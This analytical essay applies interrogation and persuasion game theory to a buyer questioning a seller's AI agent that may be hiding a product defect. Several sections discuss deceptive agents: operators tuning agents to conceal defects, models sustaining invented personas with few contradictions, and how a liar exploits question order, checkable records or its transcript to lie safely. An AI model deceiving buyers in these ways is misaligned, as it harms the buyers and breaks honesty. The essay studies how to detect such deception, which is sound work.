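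If the investigator asked nothing, she would charge every suspect and be wrong 25% of the time. Asking the question reduces her error rate to about 14%. The buyer in the running example gained nothing from partial pooling, but the investigator gains because the guilty suspects who expect strong evidence strictly prefer to confess. Ispano and Vida prove that asking beats relying on the evidence alone exactly when some types have this strict preference. More types confess as the penalty rises, and the interrogation becomes useless as the penalty shrinks to zero.

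Next, they let the investigator commit to a rule. Her best rule is the one she already follows in equilibrium, extended to cover confessions. For example, she promises to clear a telephonist who admits leaving at 5 if the call came after 11 p.m. That gives him the same expected payoff as lying did, 1/7, so he loses nothing by telling the truth. Every suspect does as well as before, and innocent people wrongly charged still make up 5.6% of all suspects. But the share of suspects who are guilty and go free falls from 8.3% to 2.8%, because the guilty no longer need extra acquittals to offset the penalties they risked by lying.

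Few investigators could stick to this rule. It requires them to clear some people who have just admitted their guilt, and to charge a telephonist because the call came at 8, even though they know the telephonist left at 7.

### Account first, evidence second

The paper's main result is that a conversation can replace the promise. The suspect gives his account. The investigator then either decides at once or shows him something about the evidence and lets him withdraw his story before deciding. She may understate her evidence but can't exaggerate it, because the suspect believes only what she can prove.

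The telephonist in the earlier example says he left at 7. If the call came before 9, the investigator proves that it did, without revealing the exact time, and asks whether he wants to change his story. An innocent man who really left at 7 knows that the call came after 7 and can't contradict him, so he sticks to his story and she clears him. A guilty man who left at 5 works out that the call is as likely to have come before 7 as after. Sticking to his story would give him 1 or −1 with equal probability, which on average is no better than the 0 he gets by withdrawing it, and in equilibrium he withdraws it. She then charges him but forgives the lie. If the call came between 9 and 11, she charges him without further discussion, and if it came after 11, she clears him.

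The guilty man again goes free only if the call came after 11. The innocent man goes free if it came between 7 and 9 or after 11, which is three of the five possible hours, as under the optimal rule. The investigator never has to do anything she would regret. When the evidence is strong, she learns the truth and acts on it. In the middle range, she thinks guilt and innocence are equally likely, so charging him is as good as clearing him.

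If she showed all her evidence at the start, suspects would fit their stories to it and she would learn nothing from them. Nobody would withdraw a lie if she punished those who did.

Police practice has moved in this direction. Early studies cited by Ispano and Vida found that officers confronted suspects with the evidence immediately, and that suspects who didn't confess at that point rarely changed their stories later. More recent training favors getting the suspect's account first. But studies of whether this works mostly count confessions, so they miss the other benefit in the model, which is that the remaining denials become more believable.

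### What carries over to an AI answerer

Ispano and Vida show that if the penalty b is 0, interrogation adds nothing to the evidence under any procedure. The penalty can come from sources other than the investigator, such as a law against false statements, a damaged reputation or the discomfort of exposure. An AI system can't be relied on to feel that discomfort, but a buyer can threaten its operator, who may lose a deposit, a lawsuit or future customers.

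That threat affects the answers only if the operator's losses reach the agent through its instructions or training. An agent tuned purely to close sales will act as if b were 0, whatever contract its operator has signed. An operator who keeps paying penalties has a reason to retune the agent, but too late to help the first buyers. Reputation is a weak penalty for an operator who can list the same agent again under a new name. A deposit held by a third party is safer, although it may have to be large. If a lie has a 5% chance of exposure, fully deterring it takes a penalty of 19 times the value of the sale.

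The buyer could also reward admissions. Ispano and Vida find that leniency worth u for confessing can replace a penalty b, with u = b/(1 + b). The same formula works for the threshold in the running example, where a deceptive seller admits the defect if the reward is at least 1 − d. With d = 0.3, the buyer would have to pay 0.7 to each of the 70% of sellers who are deceptive, an average of 0.49 across all sellers, to earn 0.3 from the others. An investigator in their model loses nothing by being lenient to the guilty. A buyer would need a similarly cheap concession, such as buying the defective product at a price that reflects the defect.

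The model also assumes that evidence never contradicts an innocent suspect. AI agents make honest mistakes, and the buyer can't tell these from lies. If the record contradicts 10% of honest agents and each of their sellers forfeits the deposit, an honest seller's average gain in the running example falls from 0.43 to 0.29. If the record contradicts honest and deceptive agents equally often, it doesn't help the buyer tell them apart.

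An answerer may not weigh the risk of exposure at all. In *Designing Interrogations*, the suspect believes only what the investigator can prove. *Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games* (2026) gives examples of a language model, playing a guilty suspect in a game, that accepted claims without proof. When the player claimed to have GPS tracking that didn't exist, the character confessed. When the player posed as the suspect's lawyer and described damning video footage, the character started to remember the crime. If a buyer bluffed an agent like this one, a confession would be informative only if an honest agent wouldn't make it under the same pressure. These examples can't settle that, because the character was guilty. Bluffing would also stop working once operators trained their agents to ask for proof.

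But commitment may be easier between machines. A software buyer could publish the program that makes its decisions, including the random draw that accepts 43% of surviving claims. Sellers would still have to believe that the buyer was running that program.

### Checking one part of a claim

*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a questioner who cannot impose penalties and can check only part of what it hears. A speaker wants a listener to accept a request. Whether the listener should accept depends on two facts. The speaker knows both, but the listener has time to check only one. In one of the paper's examples, an employer can call only one of an applicant's two previous employers. An applicant caught lying loses only the job they were asking for, so every undeserving applicant will claim to deserve it.

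Talking still helps because it tells the listener which fact to check. Suppose each fact is a score that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the listener should accept if the two scores add up to at least 1 but can check only one. A listener who ignores the speaker does best by accepting if the checked score is at least 1/2, and is wrong a quarter of the time. If the speaker chooses which score the listener checks, and the listener accepts if it is at least 2/3, the listener is wrong only a sixth of the time.

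No rule does better than that, because of what Glazer and Rubinstein call the L-principle. Suppose the employer wants only applicants who did well in both jobs. One applicant did well in both, another only in the first, and a third only in the second. Any response to the deserving applicant's claim leads to a mistake about one of the three. If the employer rejects the claim, the mistake is about the deserving applicant. If the employer accepts it after checking the first job, the applicant who did well only in that job could have made the same claim and passed. If the employer checks the second job instead, the third applicant could have done the same. So under any rule, the chances of a mistake for these three applicants add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein find the best rule by minimizing total mistakes subject to this constraint for every such trio.

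There is always a best rule that is simple. The speaker describes both facts, and the listener needs at most one toss of a fair coin to decide whether to reject the claim or which fact to check. The coin isn't always necessary, but it can prevent many mistakes. Suppose a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, the judge can examine only one, and each witness was equally likely to give any of ten versions. If the judge examines one at random and accepts the claim when that part of it holds up, the judge makes an average of 5 mistakes over the 100 possible pairs, compared with 9 under the best rule without randomness.

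Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the listener doesn't need to commit to the rule. There is an equilibrium in which deserving speakers tell the truth and undeserving ones spread their lies over the possible claims in proportions that make following the rule a best response to each claim. Glazer and Rubinstein call this surprising, but they don't think the rule's plausibility depends on it, since a listener might also follow the rule to protect its reputation.

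The same game also has worse equilibria, and people may not find the best one. *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2020) reports an experiment in which 192 people played the game for money. The sender saw two cards, each numbered from 1 to 9, and reported them to a receiver, who should accept if the cards added up to 11 or more. In half of the sessions the receiver chose which card to check, and in the other half the sender chose which card to show. The best rule is to accept any hand with a card of at least 7, which is the right decision for 66 of the 81 possible hands.

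When receivers chose which card to check, senders reported 92% of good hands truthfully but only 19% of bad ones. In line with the theory, most senders with a bad hand and one high card reported the high card correctly and inflated the low one. Receivers were less systematic. They checked the higher of the two claims 65% of the time, and none did so every time. They made the right decision in 78% of rounds, compared with 77% when the sender chose the card, which is not a significant difference. Always refusing would have been right 56% of the time.

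Receivers could have done better by following one of the rules that are optimal under commitment, which is to check the higher claim and accept only if the sender reports a good hand and the card is at least 7 and matches the report. Against these senders, that rule would have been right 85% of the time, which is over 99% of what the best possible response could achieve. It would have done so well partly because some senders admitted to bad hands when they didn't need to. Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023) later added sessions in which the receiver couldn't check anything, and confirmed that evidence helps the receiver. The players were human, so these results are weak evidence of how an AI agent would lie. But a buyer with limited time for checking could use the same rule without knowing which equilibrium it was in.

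### When commitment adds nothing

Hart, Kremer and Perry (2015), in *Evidence Games*, give more general conditions under which a questioner gains nothing by committing. In their games, the informed side can't lie but can withhold evidence. In one example, a professor negotiates his salary with a dean who wants to pay him what he is worth. Half of all professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good news, such as an accepted paper, and are worth 90. The rest have bad news and are worth 30. Professors with good news show it and get 90. The dean can't tell those who hide bad news from those who have no evidence, so both groups get 50, their average value.

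Suppose the dean could announce a salary policy in advance. To get professors to reveal bad news, the policy would have to pay them at least as much as those who report no news. But professors with bad news are worth less, so the best the dean can do is pay both groups the same, which already happens without a policy. Hart and colleagues prove more generally that committing to a policy doesn't change the outcome if every informed party wants the highest possible reward, the questioner's payoff has a single peak, and telling the whole truth has a slight advantage when nothing else is at stake. The last condition removes some implausible equilibria. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) reaches the same outcome without it in almost all such games, by ruling out equilibria from which a group of types could profitably deviate together.

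Commitment becomes valuable again if the types want different things. Hart and colleagues change the example so that half of the professors have no evidence and are worth 60. The other half have bad news, are worth 30 and want a salary as close as possible to 50, because higher pay brings unwelcome duties. Without commitment, everybody gets 45. If the dean commits to paying 30 for bad news and 75 for no news, professors with bad news reveal it, since 30 is closer to 50 than 75 is. The dean then pays half of the professors what they are worth and overpays the rest by 15, whereas without commitment every salary is off by 15. But the promise of 75 has to be binding, because the dean then knows that a professor who shows no evidence is worth 60 and would rather pay that.

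A buyer usually has to accept or reject an offer, and can't adjust the response along a continuous scale as an employer can when setting a salary. Jiang (2020), in *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games*, shows that with a yes-or-no decision, the kind of equilibrium Hart and colleagues rely on may not exist. In the example, a regulator must approve or reject an aircraft design that is equally likely to be good or bad. Two-thirds of bad designs leave the manufacturer with evidence of failures, and the regulator approves only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the design is good. If manufacturers disclosed every failure, a design with none disclosed would be 75% likely to be good and the regulator would approve it, so manufacturers would hide their failures. If they hid them all, the regulator would reject every design, and a manufacturer with a slight preference for the truth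 would disclose, since hiding gained nothing. In every equilibrium, manufacturers hide at least a quarter of the failures and the regulator rejects everything. Committing to a rule in advance wouldn't help the regulator, because to get failures disclosed, it would have to approve designs with disclosed failures as often as it approved the others.

Commitment was worth 0.13 to the buyer and nothing to the dean or to Glazer and Rubinstein's listener because only the buyer faced a speaker who could be penalized for lying. When an undeserving speaker cares only about the decision and is indifferent between lying and confessing, both must give him the same chance of acceptance, so the listener loses nothing if he lies. When he also risks a penalty for lying, he is indifferent only if lying gives him a better chance of acceptance than confessing, so the questioner accepts more bad deals if he lies.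 Penalties make answers informative, but they also give the questioner a reason to want commitment.

They also affect how to treat an agent that declines to answer. Hart and colleagues conclude that a court should be free to hold a defendant's silence against him, because committing not to can't improve its decisions. Ispano and Vida find that protecting silence can help the investigator. When no guilty suspect would otherwise confess, she does better if she must clear silent suspects whenever the evidence alone wouldn't justify a charge, provided that silent suspects she does charge suffer less than liars she has caught. Some guilty suspects then stay silent instead of lying, which makes the remaining denials more reliable. A buyer that collects deposits from liars might therefore benefit from letting an agent say "no comment" without losing its deposit.

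## Can hard questions expose a liar?

A buyer with no inspection record may still hope that lies are hard to keep up, since a deceptive agent has to invent answers that fit together while an honest one only has to report what it knows. If the deceptive agent sometimes fails, it can't copy the honest type perfectly, and the copying argument no longer holds.

### How many clean answers does it take?

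Suppose an honest agent never slips, and a deceptive agent gets through each question without contradicting itself with probability q, independently of how it did on the others. After n clean answers, the buyer's belief that the offer is sound is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7qⁿ)

The belief reaches 0.5 once qⁿ is 3/7 or less. If q is 0.9, that takes 9 clean answers. Nine questions catch 61% of deceptive agents, so they are as useful to the buyer as a record that exposes 61% of lies. If q is 0.99, the buyer needs 85 clean answers, and if q is 0.999, it needs 847. When the liar's error rate falls to a tenth, the buyer needs about ten times as many questions.

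Honest sellers make mistakes too. Suppose they give a clean answer 99% of the time, deceptive sellers do so 90% of the time, and the buyer rejects a seller at the first slip. Each further question removes honest sellers as well as deceptive ones. The buyer does best with 34 questions. About 21 of the 30 honest sellers and 2 of the 70 deceptive ones pass, for a gain of 0.19 per seller. With 100 questions, almost no deceptive sellers pass, but only 11 honest ones do, and the gain falls to 0.11.

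| Honest agent's clean answers | Deceptive agent's clean answers | Clean answers needed for a belief of 0.5 | Best number of questions | Buyer's gain per seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 9 | No limit | Approaches 0.30 |
| 100% | 99% | 85 | No limit | Approaches 0.30 |
| 99% | 90% | 9 | 34 | 0.19 |
| 99% | 98% | 84 | 152 | 0.03 |
| 99% | 99% | Never reached | 0 | 0 |

A buyer can do better than refusing at the first slip, though. In the third row, a deceptive agent is ten times as likely as an honest one to slip on any given question, and about 24 clean answers make up for one slip. A buyer who asks 100 questions and forgives up to three slips will accept 98% of honest agents and fewer than 1% of deceptive ones, and will gain 0.29. In the fourth row, a buyer who asks 1,000 questions and forgives up to 13 slips can still gain 0.21. So if the buyer sets a sensible limit on slips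 and can easily ask many questions, questioning still works despite honest mistakes, but it takes longer. More questions don't help at all only when both types slip equally often.

The assumption of independence matters at least as much. If half of the deceptive agents have a complete cover story and never slip, more questions can expose only the other half, who improvise. The 35 prepared agents remain alongside the 30 honest ones, so the buyer's belief that an agent is honest never gets above 0.46.

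### Questionnaires that hide the right answers

The calculation assumed that liars make mistakes. *Complex Questionnaires* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2014) explains why they might, using a model in which liars can work out only a limited amount about which answers pass.

The questioner wants to accept people whose profiles belong to a certain set, but can't verify answers or punish lies. It writes a list of yes-or-no questions about the profile and commits to accepting exactly the sets of answers that truthful people with acceptable profiles would give. Honest people therefore always get the right decision.

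A liar in this model abandons his true profile and tries to guess a set of answers that will pass. He can't see or copy any accepted set, but he notices regularities in them. A liar of rank 0 notices only questions that have the same answer in every accepted set. A liar of rank 1 also notices rules that link two questions, such as "if the first answer is no, the third is yes". At rank 2 he also notices rules in which two answers together determine another, and so on. He then picks at random from all the sets of answers that fit the rules he has noticed.

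In the paper's example, the questioner wants scholars interested in at least two of law, economics and history. If it asks about each field directly, it accepts any set of answers with at least two yeses. A rank-1 liar notices that in every accepted set, a no to one field comes with a yes to the other two. Only the four accepted sets fit that rule, so he always passes by following it.

Suppose the questioner asks about three books instead. A scholar will know *Sex and Reason* only if interested in both law and economics, *The Book Club Murder* only if interested in law and history, and *Which Road to the Past?* only if interested in economics and history. An acceptable scholar knows either exactly one of the books or all three. The liar can't use one answer to infer another, so all eight possible sets of answers look equally good to him, and four of them pass.

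The questioner can do still better by adding four questions, one for each acceptable profile (for example, "law and economics but not history"). The liar notices that a yes to any of these determines all his other answers, which gives him four sets of answers that pass. But if he says no to all four, he sees no restriction on his answers to the book questions, which adds eight sets that fail.

| Questionnaire | Sets of answers that pass | Sets that look possible to a rank-1 liar | His chance of passing |
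|---|---|---|---|
| Three fields | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Three books | 4 | 8 | 1/2 |
| Three books and four profiles | 4 | 12 | 1/3 |

Extra questions can help the liar. In another of the paper's examples with four acceptable profiles, adding a fourth question to a list of three raises the liar's chance of passing from 3/4 to 4/5, because the new question adds one passing set and no traps.

With many acceptable profiles, the questioner can make cheating almost impossible for a liar of any given rank. She chooses questions such that, among acceptable people, every combination of answers to any two questions occurs (or any three, for a liar of rank 2, and so on). The liar then finds no regularities and can only guess. With 100 acceptable profiles and 20 such questions, at most 100 of about a million possible sets of answers pass, so his chance is at most 1 in 10,000. By a 1973 result of Kleitman and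 Spencer, the number of suitable questions grows exponentially with the number of acceptable profiles, so the liar's chance shrinks extremely fast.

Hard questions can expose a liar only if his rank stays fixed. He always passes if his rank is at least one less than either the number of acceptable profiles or the number of questions. A rank-2 liar, for example, always passes the three book questions.

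The model's assumption that the liar looks only for patterns in the answers, and never thinks about the people who gave them, is harder to defend for an AI answerer. Glazer and Rubinstein acknowledge that a liar who could infer profiles from answers could probably respond as if he had an acceptable one. In the example, he would pose as a scholar of law and economics, saying yes to *Sex and Reason* and no to the other two books. A language model can play such a role without finding any patterns in the answers, and if it plays the role perfectly, the copying argument applies again.

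### Lies that start from the truth

Some liars stay closer to the truth. In *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2012), the questioner publishes its rules, and the liar starts from his true profile and changes only what those rules tell him to change. The wording of the rules can determine who is accepted.

Suppose a questioner wants people who have the same attitude, positive or negative, to three scenarios. It could announce that the second and third answers must match the first. Anyone can follow that instruction, so everyone passes. Now suppose it arranges the scenarios in a circle and announces that if the answers to two neighboring scenarios differ, the answer to the next one must match the second of the two. The same answers pass as before, but the rule can mislead a liar who starts from his true attitudes. If they are positive, negative, negative,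 he breaks the rule when he compares the third scenario with the first, so he changes his second answer to positive. His new answers, positive, positive, negative, break the rule at a different point. If he kept correcting his answers this way, he would go through all six combinations that break the rule and return to his true attitudes. Glazer and Rubinstein call this a "circle of lies".

An online experiment tested the idea with people who had taken a game theory course. Participants first answered three questions about themselves, such as whether they usually went to bed before midnight. They then saw six rules and had to answer again in a way that would qualify them for a lottery. Of those whose true answers already satisfied the rules, 80% gave acceptable answers the second time. So did 54% of those whom the rules led directly from their true answers to acceptable ones, and 36% of everyone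 else. Among those who succeeded, the median time was 125 seconds in the first group and 317 seconds in the last.

One test with a pass rate of 80% when the offer is sound and 36% when it isn't would raise the buyer's belief that the offer is sound from 0.30 to 0.49, just short of the threshold. But there were only eight possible sets of answers, and software can check them all almost instantly. The difficulty came from the limits of human patience and working memory, which a capable AI agent doesn't share.

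### Lies that cost effort

A liar may also succeed every time, but only with effort. Suppose the buyer has no evidence, and a convincing false "none" takes the deceptive seller effort equivalent to a fraction c of the value of a sale. If c is below 1, deceptive sellers lie three times in seven and the buyer accepts "none" with probability c, which leaves both sides indifferent. Honest sellers gain from this, but the buyer doesn't. Once c reaches 1, deceptive sellers no longer gain by lying, so the two types give different answers.

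Asking many questions can raise c, but each lie may cost an AI's operator very little. Suppose every false answer takes 1,000 extra tokens (the units of text a language model generates), which cost the operator one cent. To deter a lie about a sale that earns $1,000 in profit, the buyer would have to ask 100,000 questions, and honest agents would have to answer them all too.

Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies claims that vary in size, with larger penalties for bigger lies. The sender has a true figure between 0 and 1 and wants the receiver to think it is higher. In equilibrium, nearly every sender exaggerates, and the receiver allows for it. For example, suppose the sender wants a decision 0.1 above the true figure, loses the square of the decision's distance from that target, and incurs a penalty of twice the square of the exaggeration. A sender whose true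 figure is 0.5 then claims about 0.55, and the receiver infers 0.5. A sender who told the truth would do worse, because the receiver would discount that claim too.

This decoding breaks down near the top of the scale, because a sender with a true figure of 0.98 can't claim 1.03. Senders with high figures therefore cluster at the highest claims, however costly lying is. As the cost grows, fewer senders cluster there and claims approach the truth. As the cost vanishes, most senders do. If every seller's agent claims to be at the top of the scale, a buyer of AI services is left with the least informative claims.

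Effort is more useful when combined with checking. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2022), in *Lie Detection*, model an interview technique that asks people for details an investigator could verify. Truthful people can supply these freely, but liars have to invent them and are tempted to stay vague, because each invented detail gives the investigator something to check. The technique works better when interviewees know about it, because truthful people then add more detail. By contrast, a cue such as smiling loses its value once liars know investigators are watching for it.

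In the model, a suspect gives either a precise statement or a vague one. Innocent suspects are always precise. The effort of being precise lowers a guilty suspect's payoff, and the suspect is also penalized if the judge checks the statement, finds it false and convicts. Checking lowers the judge's payoff and is more reliable for precise statements than for vague ones.

Suppose a check costs 0.1 and is right 80% of the time for both honest and deceptive sellers. If the buyer assigns probability μ to a precise account being true, its payoffs make accepting without a check worth 2μ − 1 and checking first worth 0.8μ − 0.2(1 − μ) − 0.1, or μ − 0.3. These are equal when μ = 0.7. To keep the buyer indifferent, deceptive sellers must give precise false accounts 18% of the time and vague ones otherwise. The buyer then gains 0.17 per seller after the cost of its checks.

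This equilibrium exists only if a deceptive seller would lose by lying to a buyer who always checked. Once that condition holds, raising the effort cost doesn't reduce lying, just as raising the penalty didn't when the buyer had an inspection record. With a penalty of 0.5, raising the effort cost from 0.2 to 0.5 reduces the share of precise accounts the buyer checks from two-thirds to 42%, but deceptive sellers still lie 18% of the time. More accurate checks do reduce lying. If checks are right 90% of the time, deceptive sellers lie only 11% of the time, and the buyer's gain rises to about 0.23. Full separation again requires an effort cost as large as the value of the sale. So once constant checking would make lying unprofitable, the buyer should ask for details that make its checks more reliable, rather than details that are merely tedious to invent.

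### Liars who forget

Investigators often ask for the same story twice, because a fabricated version is harder to remember than a real event. Jehiel (2021), in *Communication with forgetful liars*, models liars who forget what they said. A sender knows a number between 0 and 1, wants the receiver to think it is as high as possible, and reports it twice. If he tells the truth the first time, he remembers doing so. If he lies, he forgets the lie but still knows the true number. He then judges how likely he is to have told each lie by how often people in his position generally tell it. If the two reports conflict, the receiver treats the number as 0.

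If liars used many different lies, a forgetful liar who was asked twice would often guess wrong about which one he had told. Jehiel shows that in equilibria without randomization there is at most one lie, which all liars share, and nobody contradicts himself. But a shared lie gains the liars little. Suppose the number is equally likely to be 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and the shared lie is "1". In equilibrium the 13 lowest types, from 0 to 0.12, tell this lie. The receiver knows that a report of 1 comes from one of them or from the type that really is 1, so he treats it as their average, about 0.127. Everyone from 0.13 to 0.99 does better by telling the truth. If the steps are 0.001, only types up to 0.043 lie. With fine enough steps the receiver learns almost everything, although nobody has any evidence and every type wants the same thing.

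Asking twice can expose a liar only if he forgets his first report. Jehiel points out that it would make no difference to a rational sender who remembered. An AI agent can usually reread its own lies in the transcript. It may overlook something in a long transcript, but it can also search the text.

Erasing the transcript might not be enough. Jehiel also considers a liar who forgets his words but knows his own strategy, so he can work out his lie from the true number. The receiver may then learn almost nothing. For instance, everyone with a low number s could claim to have 1 − s. If all numbers are equally likely, the receiver would then respond to every report with about one half. An AI agent that receives the same facts and instructions in a new conversation is in a similar position, since whatever led it to a particular lie may lead it to the same lie again.

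### How often do AI agents slip?

Some AI agents are already very consistent. In *PICon*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) questioned language models that played invented or real people, and put 63 human participants through the same procedure. Each session had 50 questions, many based on what earlier answers logically implied, and another model counted contradictions. The humans avoided contradiction in 94% of their answers, while eight groups of AI personas ranged from 54% to 98%. Four of the five groups that ran on Gemini-3-Flash scored 97% or 98%.

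If slips were independent, a persona at 97% would be almost five times as likely as a person at 94% to give 50 answers without a slip. A questioner trying to tell real people from invented ones would then have reason to suspect a perfect record. The buyer has a different problem, because its honest sellers also use AI agents. These experiments show that a model can keep up a made-up identity for 50 questions with few contradictions, but they don't show whether an agent hiding a defect slips more often than an honest one.

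The personas gave themselves away more by evasion. People gave substantive answers 86% of the time, compared with 38% to 71% for the four most consistent Gemini groups. A buyer could treat evasive answers as slips, as the judge in Ioannidis and colleagues' model does with vague statements. That helps only while being specific is harder for a deceptive agent than for an honest one, and operators can train agents to answer more fully.

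Lying may also take a model more computation. Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, gave three models 210 multiple-choice questions and told them to play a truth-teller, a liar or someone indifferent to the truth. All three generated less reasoning text as truth-tellers than in either other role. But the researchers had expected the indifferent role to take the least reasoning, since it doesn't require suppressing the truth. Because it took more than truth-telling, some of the extra reasoning may come from playing an odd role rather than from lying. The differences are averages over many prompted answers, and an outside buyer may see only the response time, which an operator can disguise with a delay.

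*Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that models became more honest the longer they reasoned. The paper's explanation is that deceptive answers occupy a smaller part of the space of possible answers, so further reasoning tends to lead away from them. Hard questions might therefore draw admissions from a model with no settled plan to deceive. It is less clear that they would work on an agent whose operator has trained it to conceal a particular defect.

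As q approaches 1, the number of questions needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − q). If honest agents' error rate doesn't also fall, they will eventually make mistakes as often as liars do. The buyer needs questions that are easy for an agent that can rely on the truth and hard for one that can't, because questions that are hard for everyone cause both types to make mistakes.

In principle, some questions could expose a liar. Kamien and Zemel, whose work Glazer and Rubinstein cite, connected lying to the problem of deciding whether any set of true-or-false values satisfies a list of logical conditions. No known method solves that problem quickly in every case. An honest agent could take consistent answers from the facts, whereas a liar might have to search for them. But a liar also knows the facts and can report most of them accurately. If the defect affects one line in a service log, the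 liar only has to change that line. Inventing a consistent account should be much harder if the defect affects thousands of connected entries, such as a year of records on output, energy use and repairs.

Questions about details that a cover story leaves out may also work if the buyer asks them in two separate conversations. An honest agent can look up the same fact both times, while a deceptive one may have to invent an answer each time. If there are ten equally plausible answers and the liar picks at random, its two answers match one time in ten, and a single match raises the buyer's belief that the agent is honest from 0.30 to 0.81. When Kim and colleagues repeated basic questions about facts such as age and family in new conversations, the five Gemini groups gave consistent answers only 79% to 92% of the time. But an equally inconsistent honest agent would also fail some of these tests,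 and an operator can defeat the tests by supplying the same notes in every conversation.

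## What does the answerer learn from each question?

The buyer asks questions to get information from the agent, but each question also gives the agent information before it replies. If the buyer asks "Why did the machine stop for two days in March?", the agent learns that the buyer has heard about the stoppage. "Has the machine ever stopped?" reveals much less. A request for the repair firm's phone number suggests that the buyer plans to call.

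Genot and Jacot (2012) argue in *How Can Questions Be Informative Before They Are Answered?* that a yes-or-no question always carries information about the questioner's strategy and never about the facts it asks about. Asking whether the machine has stopped doesn't make a stoppage any more likely, but an agent that can guess why the buyer asked can infer the buyer's aims. The buyer knows what evidence it holds but not the seller's type, so its questions can't signal that type. If the buyer's evidence affects which question it asks, though, the question signals that evidence, and the buyer is the informed side.

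Being asked about something seems to raise people's estimates of what the questioner already knows about it only slightly. In *How do the questions asked affect suspects' perceptions*, Srivatsav, Luke and colleagues (2020) had 370 people imagine that they were smuggling guns and had three separate activities to hide. The participants read transcripts of a detective's questions and rated how much the detective already knew about each activity, from 0 to 10. When the questions were broad, the average rating was 5.9 for activities the detective had asked about and 5.4 for the others. Across all versions of the questions, the effect was small (0.12 standard deviations), and adding specific details didn't have the effect the researchers predicted. The participants were only reading transcripts and had nothing at stake. An operator who sees thousands of buyers' questions, and finds out which lies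 those buyers later caught, could learn much more from them.

A question can also give away its own answer. Alceste, Jones and Kassin (2020) describe innocent suspects who learn details of a crime from leading questions and repeat them in a confession, which then seems to confirm the police account. Similarly, a buyer who asks an agent about "the bearing you replaced in March" can't treat a mention of the bearing as proof that the agent has read the service log.

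### Two figures and one record

Suppose the seller is offering a machine that makes one part per kilowatt-hour if it is sound and half a part if it is defective. Machines come in so many sizes that neither output nor electricity use is suspicious by itself. The agent must state both figures in its written offer, so to pass off a defective machine as sound, it has to either double the stated output or halve the stated electricity use. The buyer has a record of one figure from a previous customer. The agent knows this but not which figure, and each is equally likely. If the record contradicts the offer, the seller loses a deposit worth as much as the sale.

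Now suppose the buyer asks only about electricity, the figure it can check, before the agent writes its offer. A deceptive agent gives the true figure and then doubles the output in the written offer, which the buyer cannot check. The buyer has evidence on every seller but never catches a deceptive one. The copying argument applies again, so the buyer refuses every offer.

If the buyer instead asks every seller about both figures, in the same order and the same words, the agent can't tell which lie is safe. Each lie has a 50% chance of being exposed, so lying is worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 on average, and a slightly larger deposit would make it a loss on average. Deceptive sellers therefore admit the defect, and the buyer earns the full 0.3 per seller from the same records that were worthless before.

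Even the order of the questions can reveal what evidence the buyer has. If the buyer asks about both figures but tends to start with the one it can check, a deceptive agent will answer the first question truthfully and lie on the second.

| How often the buyer starts with the figure it can check | Chance of catching a lie | Deposit needed to deter lying (sale = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 |
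| 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 20% | 4 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 |
| Always | 0 | No deposit is enough |

Starting with the other figure doesn't help once agents expect it, because a buyer who starts with the checkable figure 20% of the time reveals as much as one who does so 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the agent learns nothing about the buyer's evidence only if the buyer would be equally likely to ask that question whichever record it held.

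### Two remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to choose the questions without regard to the evidence. The buyer then has to ask many questions whose answers it can't check, and honest agents have to answer them too. The buyer also can't focus on whatever looks suspicious. If its record suggests a problem in March, it still has to ask every seller about all twelve months.

If each question costs something, the buyer will be tempted to drop those it can't check, so the questions it does ask will again reveal what evidence it has. It could avoid this by writing the questions before looking at the record, or by having someone who hasn't seen the record write them. Research on police interviews gives mixed evidence on whether this changes the questions. *“Blind” Interviewing* reports that interviewers who knew nothing about a staged crime got more correct information from eyewitnesses than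 interviewers who knew the details, and more often began with a question that wasn't suggestive. But Rivard, LaBat and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of pre-interview knowledge and instructions on interviewer memory*, found that student interviewers who had seen the case details didn't ask significantly different or worse questions than those who hadn't. Both studies used witnesses, who had nothing to hide, so neither measured what a liar would learn. Software makes the separation easier to enforce, because the program that writes the questions doesn't need access to the record.

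The other remedy is to get a full account before showing any evidence, as Ispano and Vida's investigator does. Once the agent has put both figures in writing, the buyer can ask about either one, because any lie is already recorded. This works only once, because the first follow-up question shows the agent where the evidence is, and it can then lie safely about anything it hasn't yet stated. The buyer therefore has to think beforehand of everything the account should cover. If the buyer's follow-up questions also depend on earlier answers, the agent may be able to steer them by making a mistake on purpose.

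### Showing the evidence first

Some police methods instead confront the suspect with the evidence at the start. *Interrogation and Disclosure of Evidence* (Bull, 2026) compares this with showing no evidence. In the model, the chance of conviction at trial depends only on the evidence, which tends to be stronger against guilty suspects. A suspect can confess in return for a reduced sentence or deny the charge and risk a trial. The prosecutor gains from punishing the guilty and loses equally from punishing the innocent.

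If the police show the suspect their evidence, the prosecutor can match the offer to its strength. For example, a suspect with a 70% chance of conviction gets an offer of 70% of the full sentence. The decision to accept no longer depends on guilt, so innocent suspects confess as readily as guilty ones, and the police learn nothing from a confession beyond what is already in the file.

If officers withhold the evidence, every suspect gets the same offer. In Bull's numerical example, officers question only suspects whose chance of conviction is at least 50%. If everyone who denies the charge goes to trial, a guilty suspect expects 78% of the full sentence on average and an innocent one 75%. An offer of 78% therefore attracts only guilty suspects, though not all of them. If too many confessed, most of the weaker cases left would involve innocent people and the prosecutor would drop them, so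 guilty suspects would have a reason to deny. In this example, at most one guilty suspect in ten can confess before the prosecutor starts dropping cases.

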